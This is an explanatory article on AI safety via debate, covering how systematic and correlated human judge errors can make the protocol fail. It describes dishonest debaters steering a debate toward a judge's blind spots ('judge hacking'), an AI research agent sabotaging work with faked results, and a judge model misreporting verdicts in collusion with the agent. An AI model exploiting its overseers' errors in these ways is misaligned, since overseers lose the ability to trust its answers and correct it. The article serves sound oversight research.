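# Systematic human judge error in AI safety via debate

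## How debate uses a human judge, and the two kinds of error a judge can make

AI safety via debate is a method of training AI systems on questions that people cannot settle unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems receive the same question and each commits to an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so over many debates both systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. The debates mainly supply a training signal, and once training is over the system can answer without debating. To save human time, the proposal also has a separate model learn to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. Here, "judge" means either the human or this model.

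Debate is meant for systems that know more than the people supervising them. Today's chatbots learn largely from human preferences. People compare outputs, and training pushes the system towards the ones they like. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. In *Writeup*, their account of experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare training a system beyond that point to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has an incentive to be lazy, or wrong in ways a layperson will not notice. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Debate is like hiring a second physicist who is paid for finding faults in the first one's answers.

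Debate relies on the premise, stated by Irving and colleagues, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In their example, a person asks where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska, the other says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. The Alaska debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The Bali debater replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and if the first debater has no answer to that, Bali wins. The judge doesn't need a full list of considerations for and against each place, because a debater who knew of a fatal flaw in Bali would have raised it.

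The passport objection helps the Alaska side only if it changes the judge's mind, and the reply helps the other side only if it changes the judge's mind back. If the judge dismisses passport problems no matter what the debaters say, the Alaska side can't win with that objection even if it is true. Irving and colleagues therefore treat the premise as an empirical claim, to be tested for each kind of question and judge.

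In the original game, neither system has to lie, and both may defend the same answer. Experiments instead usually assign an honest debater to argue for the correct answer and a dishonest debater to argue for an incorrect one. If the honest debater wins against the best available lie, training should favour honesty.

### Recursive debate and the computation it shortens

Free-form argument favored dishonest debaters in the early OpenAI trials, which used people as debaters. Barnes and colleagues watched dishonest debaters ignore awkward questions, pretend to misunderstand them, and repeat the most appealing part of their case. So the team moved to a stricter format, called recursive debate. The debaters pick one disputed claim, the next round concerns only that claim, and the process repeats until they reach a simple, very narrow question, called a leaf question. The judge's ruling on that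 question decides the whole debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The coder defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, saying that an outside library does not behave as the coder claims. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. A person can check the version in about a minute, without reading the pull request.

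Recursive debate greatly reduces the number of questions the judge must answer. If each claim splits into *q* smaller claims and the splitting goes *d* levels deep, checking every claim at the lowest level takes *q*<sup>*d*</sup> questions, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes. With ten parts and six levels, that is a million questions. A recursive debate follows a single path down and can end with one question. The claim at the end of that path can stand in for the rest because both sides had reason to steer the debate towards the claims where their case was strongest. Similarly, one game of Go between strong players is evidence of who is better, even though it passes over nearly all the possible moves.

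To reason about this, theorists replace the judge with a mathematical object, the human oracle, or H. In the notation of a 2025 post from UK AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, it has the form

H: X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y the set of answers, and ΔY the set of probability distributions over answers. Given "Is the production server running version 2?", H might return "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. Putting the question to the judge once means drawing one answer from that distribution.

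The other object is M, the long computation that debate shortens. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes M as a set of instructions in ordinary language, with steps that consult human judgement. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), M generates every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge evaluate every leaf. M is too long to run in practice. M(H) is the result of running M with a particular judge H, and a debate is a way to find M(H) with much less work.

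Trusting a debate therefore means believing both that it gives the same answer as M(H) and that M(H) is true. Even with a flawless judge, the debate's answer can differ from M(H), for instance when a dishonest debater presents an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate. If the judge would have gone wrong at the leaves that matter, M(H) is itself wrong, and a debate between flawless debaters gives the same wrong answer. Most of the proofs about debate concern whether it matches M(H), while the truth of M(H) depends on what people are like.

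### Random, systematic and correlated error

Very different judges could each correctly answer about 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no leaf questions about software, of the sort that settled the pull request.

The judge may be careless, in which case H puts probability 0.9 on the correct answer to every question. The mistakes come from lapses of attention, so a second pass through the list will again produce roughly 100 wrong answers, but only about ten questions will be wrong both times. This is random error. It varies each time a question is asked, and pooling independent answers cancels it out.

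Suppose instead that a trusting judge believes whatever the official documentation says, and the documentation is out of date for 100 of the 1,000 questions. H puts all its probability on the wrong answer for those 100 and on the right answer for the other 900. The score is still 90%, but the judge makes the same 100 mistakes on every pass. This is systematic error, a mistake the judge makes consistently on a kind of question or argument. Testing the two judges for consistency would make the trusting one look better, because its answers never change.

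If the single judge is replaced by a panel of nine people who all trust the documentation, they vote nine to nothing for the wrong answer on each of the 100 questions, and their unanimity looks like confirmation. Error is correlated when several judges, or several pieces of evidence, tend to go wrong together. Correlation comes in degrees, since real panels share some blind spots and not others. Correlated error is also distinct from systematic error. If each of the nine had a different blind spot, each would err systematically, but the other eight would still outvote the mistake.

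The two kinds of error need different remedies. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues model each of the judge's answers as an independent random draw, so asking often enough averages out the variation. This doesn't help with the trusting judge, whose answers don't vary. According to the UK AISI post, where H is systematically wrong, M has to ask different questions. With the trusting judge, M might ask what version number the running program displays instead of how the library behaves.

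Training also responds differently to the two kinds of error. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones. With the careless judge, a false claim at a leaf wins only one time in ten, so on balance training discourages it. But a false claim that happens to match outdated documentation wins every time with the trusting judge, so training reinforces it just as it would a true claim.

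### What makes an error predictable

The debaters' choices determine which leaf the judge sees, so a 10% error rate on a random sample of questions does not limit the dishonest side to winning 10% of debates. A dishonest coder can exploit the trusting judge by writing a faulty program whose only false step is one that the documentation supports. A dishonest reviewer can attack a true step in a sound program if the documentation contradicts that step. One exploitable leaf may be enough for the dishonest side to win. However, the honest opponent may anticipate this and steer the debate to a different leaf, and debate formats differ in how much choice they give each side.

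To exploit a judge's systematic error, a debater has to know which questions it affects. A judge who had misremembered 100 unrelated facts would err as consistently as the judge who trusts stale documentation, but those questions share no feature that a debater could use to identify them in advance. Stale documentation is recognisable, so a debater that has learned that it misleads the judge can exploit the error on new questions.

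A debater could learn to predict the judge's errors in at least two ways. It could learn from its pretraining text. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumes that pretrained models already know a good deal about human judgment, and has the debaters use this knowledge to predict the judge's answers. A debater could also learn from the reward, by trying arguments and keeping those that win. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a 2025 list of open problems, describes the danger as the difference between R\*, the reward for answers that are correct, and R, the reward that fallible people actually give. A model good enough to predict R − R\* can learn to give answers that people reward more than they should. Winning a debate through the judge's errors is called judge hacking. It does not require any intention to deceive. *AI Safety Needs Social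 Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that a system trained on human verdicts might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best.

A small experiment in the 2018 paper shows how a judge's errors change when debaters choose the evidence. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its bright pixels. With random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time, and its mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits. Then an honest and a dishonest player, each committed to a label, took turns revealing pixels, and the honest player won on 88.9% of images. The successful lies clustered on 8s and 9s, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not point to the dark gap that rules out an 8.

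So debate made errors much rarer but more systematic. It is unclear how far this applies to human judges. The players chose each move by searching thousands of continuations and checking how the judge would decide each one. No debater can test moves on a human judge this way, though a good enough predictive model of the judge would come closer.

### How the worry entered the field

The founding paper already had a section on whether people believe what they want to hear. It discussed belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's prior beliefs rather than by its logic. The first possible remedy Irving and colleagues listed was a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, which would help to the extent that the judges' prior beliefs differ. They also noted that strong debaters would learn to reduce the bias or increase it, depending on which is easier.

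Irving and Askell made the judge the main subject a year later. They described debate as amplifying a judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge who adjusts when someone points out the bias could end up giving unbiased verdicts, while one who welcomes statements that confirm the bias could become more biased. This suggested that debate works only if the judge's ability is above some threshold, though they called the threshold an intuition and allowed that it might differ for every question. They asked social scientists to find out where people fall relative to the threshold, using human debaters until AI systems could argue well enough.

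In one of their own informal trials, experts debated a point of theoretical computer science before laypeople. Even the layperson who followed the debate live picked the dishonest expert, having misunderstood the question. The honest expert didn't notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. Later in 2019, Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, but found free-form debates still unreliable when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on each.

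By 2025, Anthropic and UK AISI had both listed systematic human error as a problem on their agendas. Anthropic distinguished noisy oversight from oversight with systematic errors, and called systematic errors that a model can learn to exploit the most challenging case. At UK AISI, Buhl and colleagues made good human input a key assumption of their safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting), and expected it to be among the hardest parts to secure.

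UK AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, states the problem most fully. A model produces outputs whose quality can be known in principle, even if nobody can see it immediately. The people rating them know less about the task than the model does, and they have idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. The problem is how to use their ratings to train the model to produce outputs that are actually good. The agenda treats this as mechanism design, which means choosing rules that lead fallible participants to good results. Its proposals include pooling several raters' judgments, letting raters talk before they rate, and giving more weight to confident answers. Weighting by confidence could backfire with someone like the trusting judge, who may be as sure of the 100 wrong answers as of the 900 right ones.

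Later papers have raised the same concern. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, puts biased and context-sensitive judgement first among five bottlenecks in human supervision. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the human at the end of the chain as fast becoming its weak link, because training passes human errors into the system. In October 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this concern on 369 human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using debates in which one side's arguments exploited a particular bias.

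## Finding where the guarantee depends on the judge

Theorists have proved that debate works under certain conditions, some of which concern the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state these clearly in their 2023 proof for doubly-efficient debate. In the original theory, the honest debater had unlimited computing power, which no real system has. In the newer protocols, the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem directly would take, and the number of questions for the judge doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

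The motivating case for doubly-efficient debate is a contract written by an AI. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. But if lawyers had to read each contract in full, every training example would be expensive. Under doubly-efficient debate, a human rater would see a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract.

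### What the theorem guarantees

The simplest version assumes a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question. One debater writes out every step of M, the long computation that debate shortens. Wherever M calls for human judgement, this debater fills in the answer it expects the judge to give. The other debater claims that one step is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If every step is right, the judge rejects any such claim. If the final result is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest opponent can find it by running M.

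The main theorem allows for people answering the same question differently. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and M is a plan for combining the published studies. One instruction is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The first debater must state how likely a person is to see such a flaw in a given study, say 0.75. The two debaters then generate a random number that neither can control alone, and use it to decide whether the study counts as flawed in this run. If the second debater disputes the 0.75, the debate stops and human raters check the study for such a flaw. The first debater wins if the share who see one is close enough to 75%.

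If the true probability is 0.75 and the raters answer independently, the share of 1,000 answers that report a flaw will usually fall within three percentage points of 75%. Four times as many answers would halve that margin, so with enough answers the poll can measure the judge's probability as precisely as the protocol requires.

The precision required depends on how sensitive M is to small changes in the judge's answers. If M has a million steps, a tiny error in each predicted probability could add up to a different result. The theorem therefore assumes that M is K-Lipschitz, which means that for any other judge H′ and any input,

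|P[M(H) = 1] − P[M(H′) = 1]| < K × the largest difference between H and H′ on any question.

Here "1" stands for a yes, and the difference between two judges is the difference in their probabilities of saying yes. If two judges never differ by more than one percentage point on any question, replacing one with the other changes M's probability of answering yes by less than K percentage points. Every computation meets this condition for some K, but K may be as large as the number of steps. The theorem is most useful when K stays small no matter how many steps M takes.

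If M meets the condition and, with this judge, gives the right answer at least two thirds of the time, the debater on the correct side wins with probability at least 3/5, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that probability. The number of human answers grows with K² and not with the length of M, but the constants in the proof are far from practical. With K = 1, they come to about 20 million answers for one disputed step.

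Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Any doubt about applying the theorem to people is therefore about its assumptions.

### "Correct" means what the judge would say

The theorem defines the right answer as M(H), whatever mistakes the judge makes. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the paper, sets the same standard: debate should give the same training incentives as unlimited human judgement would.

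Suppose nine raters in ten see a flaw in a sound study because its conclusion surprises them. A debater that states a 0.9 probability of a flaw survives any challenge, while one that states 0.1 because the study is sound loses as soon as its opponent sends the question to the raters. So training rewards debaters for predicting the raters' mistake. If the raters react this way to every study that found no benefit from caffeine, M(H) drops most of those studies and may report a benefit that doesn't exist. The theorem guarantees that the debate reproduces that result.

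The Lipschitz condition limits how far changes in the judge's answers can move the result, but with K = 5 this helps only if the judge's errors are all small. If the real judge never differs by more than 0.01 from an ideal judge who is always right, the probability of a yes from M differs by less than 0.05. But the trusting judge, who believes outdated documentation, gives probability 0 to some answers that the ideal judge gives probability 1. Even if this happens on a single question, the largest difference is 1 and the bound is 5, which is uninformative because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A K far below 1 would make the bound informative, but then no judge's answers could change the result much, and M would hardly be using human judgement.

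The condition therefore covers small inaccuracies on many questions but not one large inaccuracy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate could still work if the judge were wrong on some subset of questions, either chosen at random or arbitrary but limited in size. Random errors may miss the steps that decide a result, while an arbitrary subset may consist of exactly those steps. Later work introduced the error budget, which is a limit on the size of the arbitrary subset.

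### How few answers a verdict can rest on

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a verifier, the formal counterpart of the judge, must inspect to decide a debate correctly. This count includes everything the verifier reads, including any part of the original input.

For a problem written as a circuit of *s* simple logic gates, they prove that log₂(*s*) + 3 bits are enough. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The verifier reads the name of that gate, which takes log₂(*s*) bits, and then three more bits for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the verifier reads 23 bits, 20 of which identify the gate, and doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit.

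The paper's main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can efficiently decide. The number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must inspect at least about log₂(*n*) bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues present these results as a way to make oversight cheaper, because human time is expensive. But their verifier never makes a mistake when checking a gate. If a person judges the disputed step instead, the verdict on the whole computation can depend on that one judgment. Nothing else in the transcript can correct a mistake, because the verifier checks nothing else.

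### A wrong leaf that reverses the verdict

Suppose a coder claims that a program is safe to release and a reviewer denies it. The program is safe if it calculates refunds correctly and rejects expired passwords. It calculates refunds correctly if either the payment library or the program rounds the amounts properly. It rejects expired passwords if either the server checks their dates or the database deletes them. The debate ends at a leaf question about one of these last four conditions.

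| Leaf question | Truth | Trusting judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the payment library round correctly? | No | Yes |
| Does the program do its own rounding? | No | No |
| Does the server check the dates of passwords? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the database delete expired passwords? | No | No |

According to its documentation, the library rounds correctly, but the installed version doesn't. The program gets refunds wrong, so it is unsafe and the reviewer is the honest debater.

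The rules follow a game that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in one of their proofs. When both parts of a claim must hold, the reviewer picks which part to attack. When either part is enough, the coder picks which part to defend. If the reviewer attacks the refunds, the coder chooses the library question and wins because the judge wrongly trusts the documentation. If the reviewer attacks the passwords, the coder chooses the server question and wins with a true answer. The reviewer has no other options, so the wrong side wins whenever both debaters play well, even though the judge is right about three of the four leaves. If the judge got all four right, the reviewer would win by attacking the refunds.

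In this debate, the dishonest debater is the coder, who controls where the debate goes by choosing between the two refund questions. The reviewer can foresee that the debate will reach the bad leaf but can't prevent it.

Now suppose the server doesn't check password dates either. The reviewer can attack this second fault instead of the refunds. The true answer to both password questions is "no", the judge gets both right, and the reviewer wins. But to choose the passwords, the reviewer has to know that the judge trusts documentation. A reviewer who opened with the refunds, perhaps because that fault is more serious, would still lose.

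An honest coder can be in the same position. Suppose the program is safe and the library rounds correctly, but this time the documentation wrongly says it doesn't. A dishonest reviewer attacks the refunds. If the program also does its own rounding, the coder defends that leaf and wins, but if the refunds are correct only because of the library, the coder loses.

The honest debater can be sure of winning only if it has a plan under which the judge rules in its favour at every leaf the opponent could reach. Errors at other leaves do no harm. So the honest debater is safer when it has several independent ways to support a true claim or refute a false one. The most dangerous case is a false claim whose only flaw is one the judge can't see.

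The simple protocol, in which one debater writes out all of M, gives an honest debater less freedom to avoid the judge's errors. A fixed computation has only one correct record, and a dishonest opponent may point to any step the judge will wrongly reject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version in which the first debater supplies its own argument and M only checks it. An honest debater could then choose a sound argument that avoids the judge's errors, if one exists.

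*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Voudouris and colleagues predict that adding judges who share the same bias won't help, though a diverse jury might. They also argue that a protocol must hold up on the worst claims an adversary can reach, which is harder than doing well on average.

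### What selection does to a low error rate

Most experiments on debate measure average performance. Carro and colleagues note this about their own work, in which researchers assigned the statements that the debaters defended. A short calculation shows how much measuring only the average matters when debaters choose the questions themselves.

Suppose the judge gets one question in 1,000 wrong. On a question drawn at random, the chance of an error is 0.1%. If errors fall independently, the chance that a set of *N* questions contains at least one is

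1 − 0.999<sup>*N*</sup>.

The chance of at least one error is 9.5% for 100 questions, 63% for 1,000, and about 99.995% for 10,000, where the expected number of errors is ten. A debater who can put any of those 10,000 questions before the judge, and can tell which ones the judge gets wrong, almost certainly has a question to exploit.

The debate's rules determine how many questions a debater can reach. A claim that splits into ten parts at each of four levels has 10,000 leaves. If the honest debater writes out the whole argument and the dishonest one may challenge any leaf, the dishonest one can reach all 10,000. If the two take turns choosing, each controls two of the four levels. Once the honest debater settles on a plan that would win with a perfect judge, the dishonest one can steer to only 10 × 10 = 100 leaves, and the chance that at least one of them is exploitable falls to 9.5%. An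 honest debater who can predict the judge's errors and has a second plan available can reduce the risk further. Turn-taking therefore offers real protection, but 9.5% is still about 95 times the error rate on random questions.

If the debater can spot only one in ten of the errors, the chance of finding a usable one among 10,000 questions drops from 99.995% to 63%.

The assumption that errors are independent matters more, because real errors tend to cluster. If all of the judge's mistakes concern software documentation, a debate about arithmetic may contain none and a debate about libraries may contain hundreds. So 99.995% isn't a forecast of how often real debates would fail. A debater with some control over the subject can also steer the debate toward a cluster. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes an extreme case, in which trained debaters send the judge a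 strange set of questions, most of which are among the small fraction the judge gets wrong. A judge who is 99.9% accurate on ordinary questions could then be wrong in most debates.

Making the judge more accurate on average is a hard way to solve this. To keep the chance of any error among 10,000 questions to 1%, the judge could be wrong only about once in a million questions. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million test questions without a mistake, even if errors were independent. A designer will usually make more progress by finding which kinds of question the judge gets wrong and whether the debaters can lead the debate to them.

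### Whether the full computation survives the errors

Irving turns the two conditions for trusting a debate, that M(H) is true and that the debate matches it, into a two-part test of safety. The first part is whether M, run in full, and every slightly altered version of it would be safe. The second is whether training on debate produces one of those versions. The test includes altered versions because training never reproduces M exactly.

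A judge's bias can cause a failure in the first part of the test before training begins. In the release example, suppose nobody debates and the trusting judge answers all four leaf questions. The judge says yes to the library and the server, so refunds and passwords both pass and M approves the release. Any debate that reproduces this computation will approve it too. Better debaters or longer training can't change that, though they might help with a failure in the second part.

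Buhl and colleagues build the same division into their safety case, which concerns an AI agent doing AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline data centre, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends out something like a research paper. The main fear is sabotage, such as faked results. The argument has four steps:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to as well as possible.
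2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction small once the agent is in use.
4. Errors that rare can't add up to a disaster.

The second step contains Irving's test. The agent's answers must match those of a slightly altered M, and the answers of any such M must be true for most tasks. For those answers to be true, M must have a sound way of breaking questions down, accurate human input, and results that small changes don't overturn.

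The assumption of good human input requires limits on people's systematic errors about the world and on the systematic errors of the model that stands in for people. Buhl and colleagues suggest supporting the first requirement with trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare human verdicts with ground truth. They warn that this might not be enough, because accuracy in checkable subjects may not carry over to uncheckable ones, people may have biases that nobody has identified, and nobody yet knows how low the error rate has to be. Their main worry about the judge model is that it might deliberately misreport human judgement, possibly in collusion with the agent in training.

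They chose AI research partly because they expect less moral and emotional bias there, though they still expect cognitive biases and faulty reasoning. Irving points to a bias specific to this field: people like to believe new safety schemes will work. An agent asked to evaluate such a scheme could gain by telling people that it will work.

Without good human input, the second step of the safety case fails, and so does the fourth, which depends on it. The fourth step compares the number of bad actions the agent is likely to take with the number that sabotage would require. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions and sabotage requires 20 bad ones. An error rate of 0.1% gives one bad action on average, far fewer than 20. If the judge's biases allow an error rate of 5%, the average is 50, more than enough for sabotage. The errors may also be worse than average, since an agent intent on sabotage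 would choose actions that the judge can't recognise as bad.

Other parts of the safety case lose value too. The safety case requires evidence that the agent hasn't avoided trying strategies that would earn high reward. Buhl and colleagues note that this evidence is much more useful if the reward is trustworthy, because more exploration under a bad reward may not lead to better results. With the trusting judge, a debater would discover through thorough exploration that outdated documentation wins debates.

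As a final safeguard, a separate copy of the model debates several times whether the finished paper is true, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently had a one-in-ten chance of missing a false claim, three debates would cut the risk to one in 1,000. But a false claim that gets through because it matches something the judge wrongly believes will pass all three.

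## Calculating what repeated questions and more judges can correct

Running a debate several times, asking a judge the same question again and putting it to a panel all rely on mistakes cancelling out. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, describes when this happens for questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the voters' mistakes are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

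If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 98% of the time. With 201 judges the figure is 99.8%, and with 301 it is 99.98%. Each extra hundred judges cuts the chance of a wrong verdict roughly tenfold, so the error falls exponentially with panel size. Panels of better judges can be much smaller. If nine careless judges each had a 10% chance of a slip on any software question, their majority verdict would be wrong on fewer than one question in 1,000.

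This works because the share of correct votes in a large panel is usually close to each judge's own accuracy. If that accuracy is 60%, the share is unlikely to drop below half. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time on this question, the share will usually be near 40%, and a majority of the 101 judges will be right only about 2% of the time. A majority of three such judges would be right 35% of the time, so enlarging the panel makes the verdict less likely to be correct.

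### Why good average accuracy is not enough

Suppose a test set has 1,000 questions. Each judge has a 60% chance of being right on 800 of them and a 40% chance on the other 200. A single judge gets about 560 right. A majority vote of 101 judges, who err independently on each question, gets about 788 right. A designer would choose the panel based on this test. But a dishonest debater who can steer the debate to one of the 200 harder questions fools a single judge 60% of the time and the panel 98% of the time.

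The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why this problem is hard to avoid. Voters' mistakes are plausibly independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences all of them, such as the evidence they share. But some evidence is misleading, and when we hold it fixed, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Condorcet's two main assumptions therefore rarely hold together. A newer theorem assumes only that voters tend to be competent, meaning that an accuracy of 60% is at least as common as one of 40%, 70% at least as common as 30%, and so on. Under this assumption, larger groups still do better on average, but their accuracy levels off at the share of cases where the facts point voters towards the truth, plus half the share where the facts point neither way. For the 1,000 questions above, that limit is 80%.

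Asking one person the same question many times works the same way, because the majority answer is almost always the one that person is more likely to give. Suppose that, on a list of 1,000 questions, a mistaken belief gives someone a 90% chance of getting each of 60 questions wrong, and they have a 5% chance of a slip on each of the other 940. One pass through the list produces about 54 errors from the belief and 47 slips. After many passes, the majority answers contain no slips, but they are wrong on all 60 questions affected by the belief, slightly more than in a single pass. Even removing the slips requires each answer to be independent of the earlier ones, and people often remember what they said last time.

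### How correlation shrinks a panel

A panel can outvote a mistaken belief that only one member holds. But judges who never meet and vote in secret can still share mistakes, because they learned the same methods or read the same misleading evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is normal in courtrooms and many expert panels. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to interpret the evidence correctly, but it doesn't add evidence. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

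Judges in a debate are in the same position. They all read the same transcript, and the dishonest debater wrote half of it to mislead them.

Statisticians describe how strongly two judges' errors go together with a correlation coefficient, ρ. It is 0 if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same questions. Let *e* be each judge's error rate, and count a wrong vote as 1 and a right vote as 0. Each vote then has variance *e*(1 − *e*), and any two votes have covariance ρ*e*(1 − *e*). Adding up all the votes and all the pairs in a panel of *n*, the share of wrong votes has variance

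*e*(1 − *e*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

For *m* independent judges the variance would be *e*(1 − *e*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes that would pin down the share of wrong votes equally well:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

For positive ρ this never exceeds 1/ρ, however large *n* becomes.

| Correlation ρ | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges | Limit |
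|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The formula is standard in statistics. Faes, Molenberghs and colleagues (2009), in *The Effective Sample Size and an Alternative Small-Sample Degrees-of-Freedom Method*, derive the formula and its limit, and show that the formula also holds for yes-or-no data. One of their examples combines two trials of treatments for ovarian cancer, with 793 patients in total. The correlation between patients in the same trial was only 0.038, but it made the 793 patients equivalent to just 49 independent ones. With that correlation, a single trial could never be equivalent to more than about 26 independent patients, however many it enrolled. An analysis that ignored the correlation gave a highly significant result (p < 0.0001), while one that allowed for it gave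 p = 0.17.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. The same formula applies to AI models that replace human judges. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimated that teams of copies of one language model debating among themselves could never be worth more than about 1.2 to 1.8 independent members.

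If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.01, a panel of any size is worth at most 100 independent votes, and a correlation that small is very hard to detect. Two judges with error rates of 10% are both wrong on about 10 questions in 1,000 if their errors are independent, and on about 10.9 if the correlation is 0.01. With only one pair of judges, it would take around 50,000 questions with known answers before that difference was twice the size of the chance variation.

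The effective number of votes describes how much the vote share varies, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. In an "opinion leader" model, for example, each judge copies one influential source with probability *q* and otherwise decides independently. Suppose the source and the judges all have error rates of 10%. Two judges' errors are linked only when both copy, so their correlation is ρ = *q*². *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates the opinion-leader model into covariance and correlation more generally. If *q* is 0.4, the correlation is 0.16 and the effective number of votes is at most about six. When the source is wrong, 40% of judges copy its mistake and another 6% make their own, for a total of 46%, so a large enough panel still reaches the right answer almost every time. If *q* is 0.5, the total is 55%, and a large panel repeats the source's mistakes. Raising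 the correlation from 0.16 to 0.25 therefore raises the panel's error rate from almost zero to 10%.

### A shared blind spot

A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, works through the simplest kind of correlated error. Every vote is wrong on a fraction *e* of questions and right on the rest. A single vote therefore has an error rate of *e*, and so does a majority of any number of votes. The panel whose members all trust outdated documentation behaves this way.

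Most panels would have random errors as well. Let *b* be the share of questions in the blind spot. Then

panel's error rate = *b* + (1 − *b*) × (error rate of *n* independent judges on the other questions).

The second term shrinks quickly as the panel grows, while *b* stays the same. Suppose that 11 of 1,000 questions fall in the blind spot and that each judge has an independent 9% chance of error on the other 989. Each judge then gets about 100 questions wrong, as the careless and trusting judges did. A panel of three gets about 34 wrong, and a panel of nine gets between 11 and 12 wrong. Panels of 101 or more get 11 wrong, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first nine judges.

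### The worst case for a given correlation

In the blind-spot example, *e* and ρ are both about 0.1. A designer who had measured these two numbers would not know how the errors were arranged, but could still calculate how bad a large panel might be.

For each question, let *W* be the share of a very large panel that gets it wrong. Across all the questions, *W* has mean *e* and variance ρ*e*(1 − *e*). The majority goes wrong when *W* is more than one half. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity with a known mean and variance can be far above its mean. If *e* is below one half, it gives

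panel's error rate ≤ ρ*e*(1 − *e*) / [ρ*e*(1 − *e*) + (½ − *e*)²].

With *e* = ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.009/0.169, or about 5.3%. For a smaller panel, 1/*m* replaces ρ, where *m* is the effective number of votes. Nine judges with the same *e* and ρ count as five effective votes, so the bound is about 10%.

Machine learning researchers use this bound for combining many weak classifiers. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) proves it in several equivalent forms, and *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) still uses it. The 2015 paper also shows when some pattern of errors reaches the bound exactly, if ties count as mistakes. With *e* = ρ = 0.1, this happens when the judges split evenly on about 53 questions in 1,000 and each has a 7.75% chance of error on the others. If slightly more than half the judges are wrong on those 53, a large panel gets essentially all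 of them wrong.

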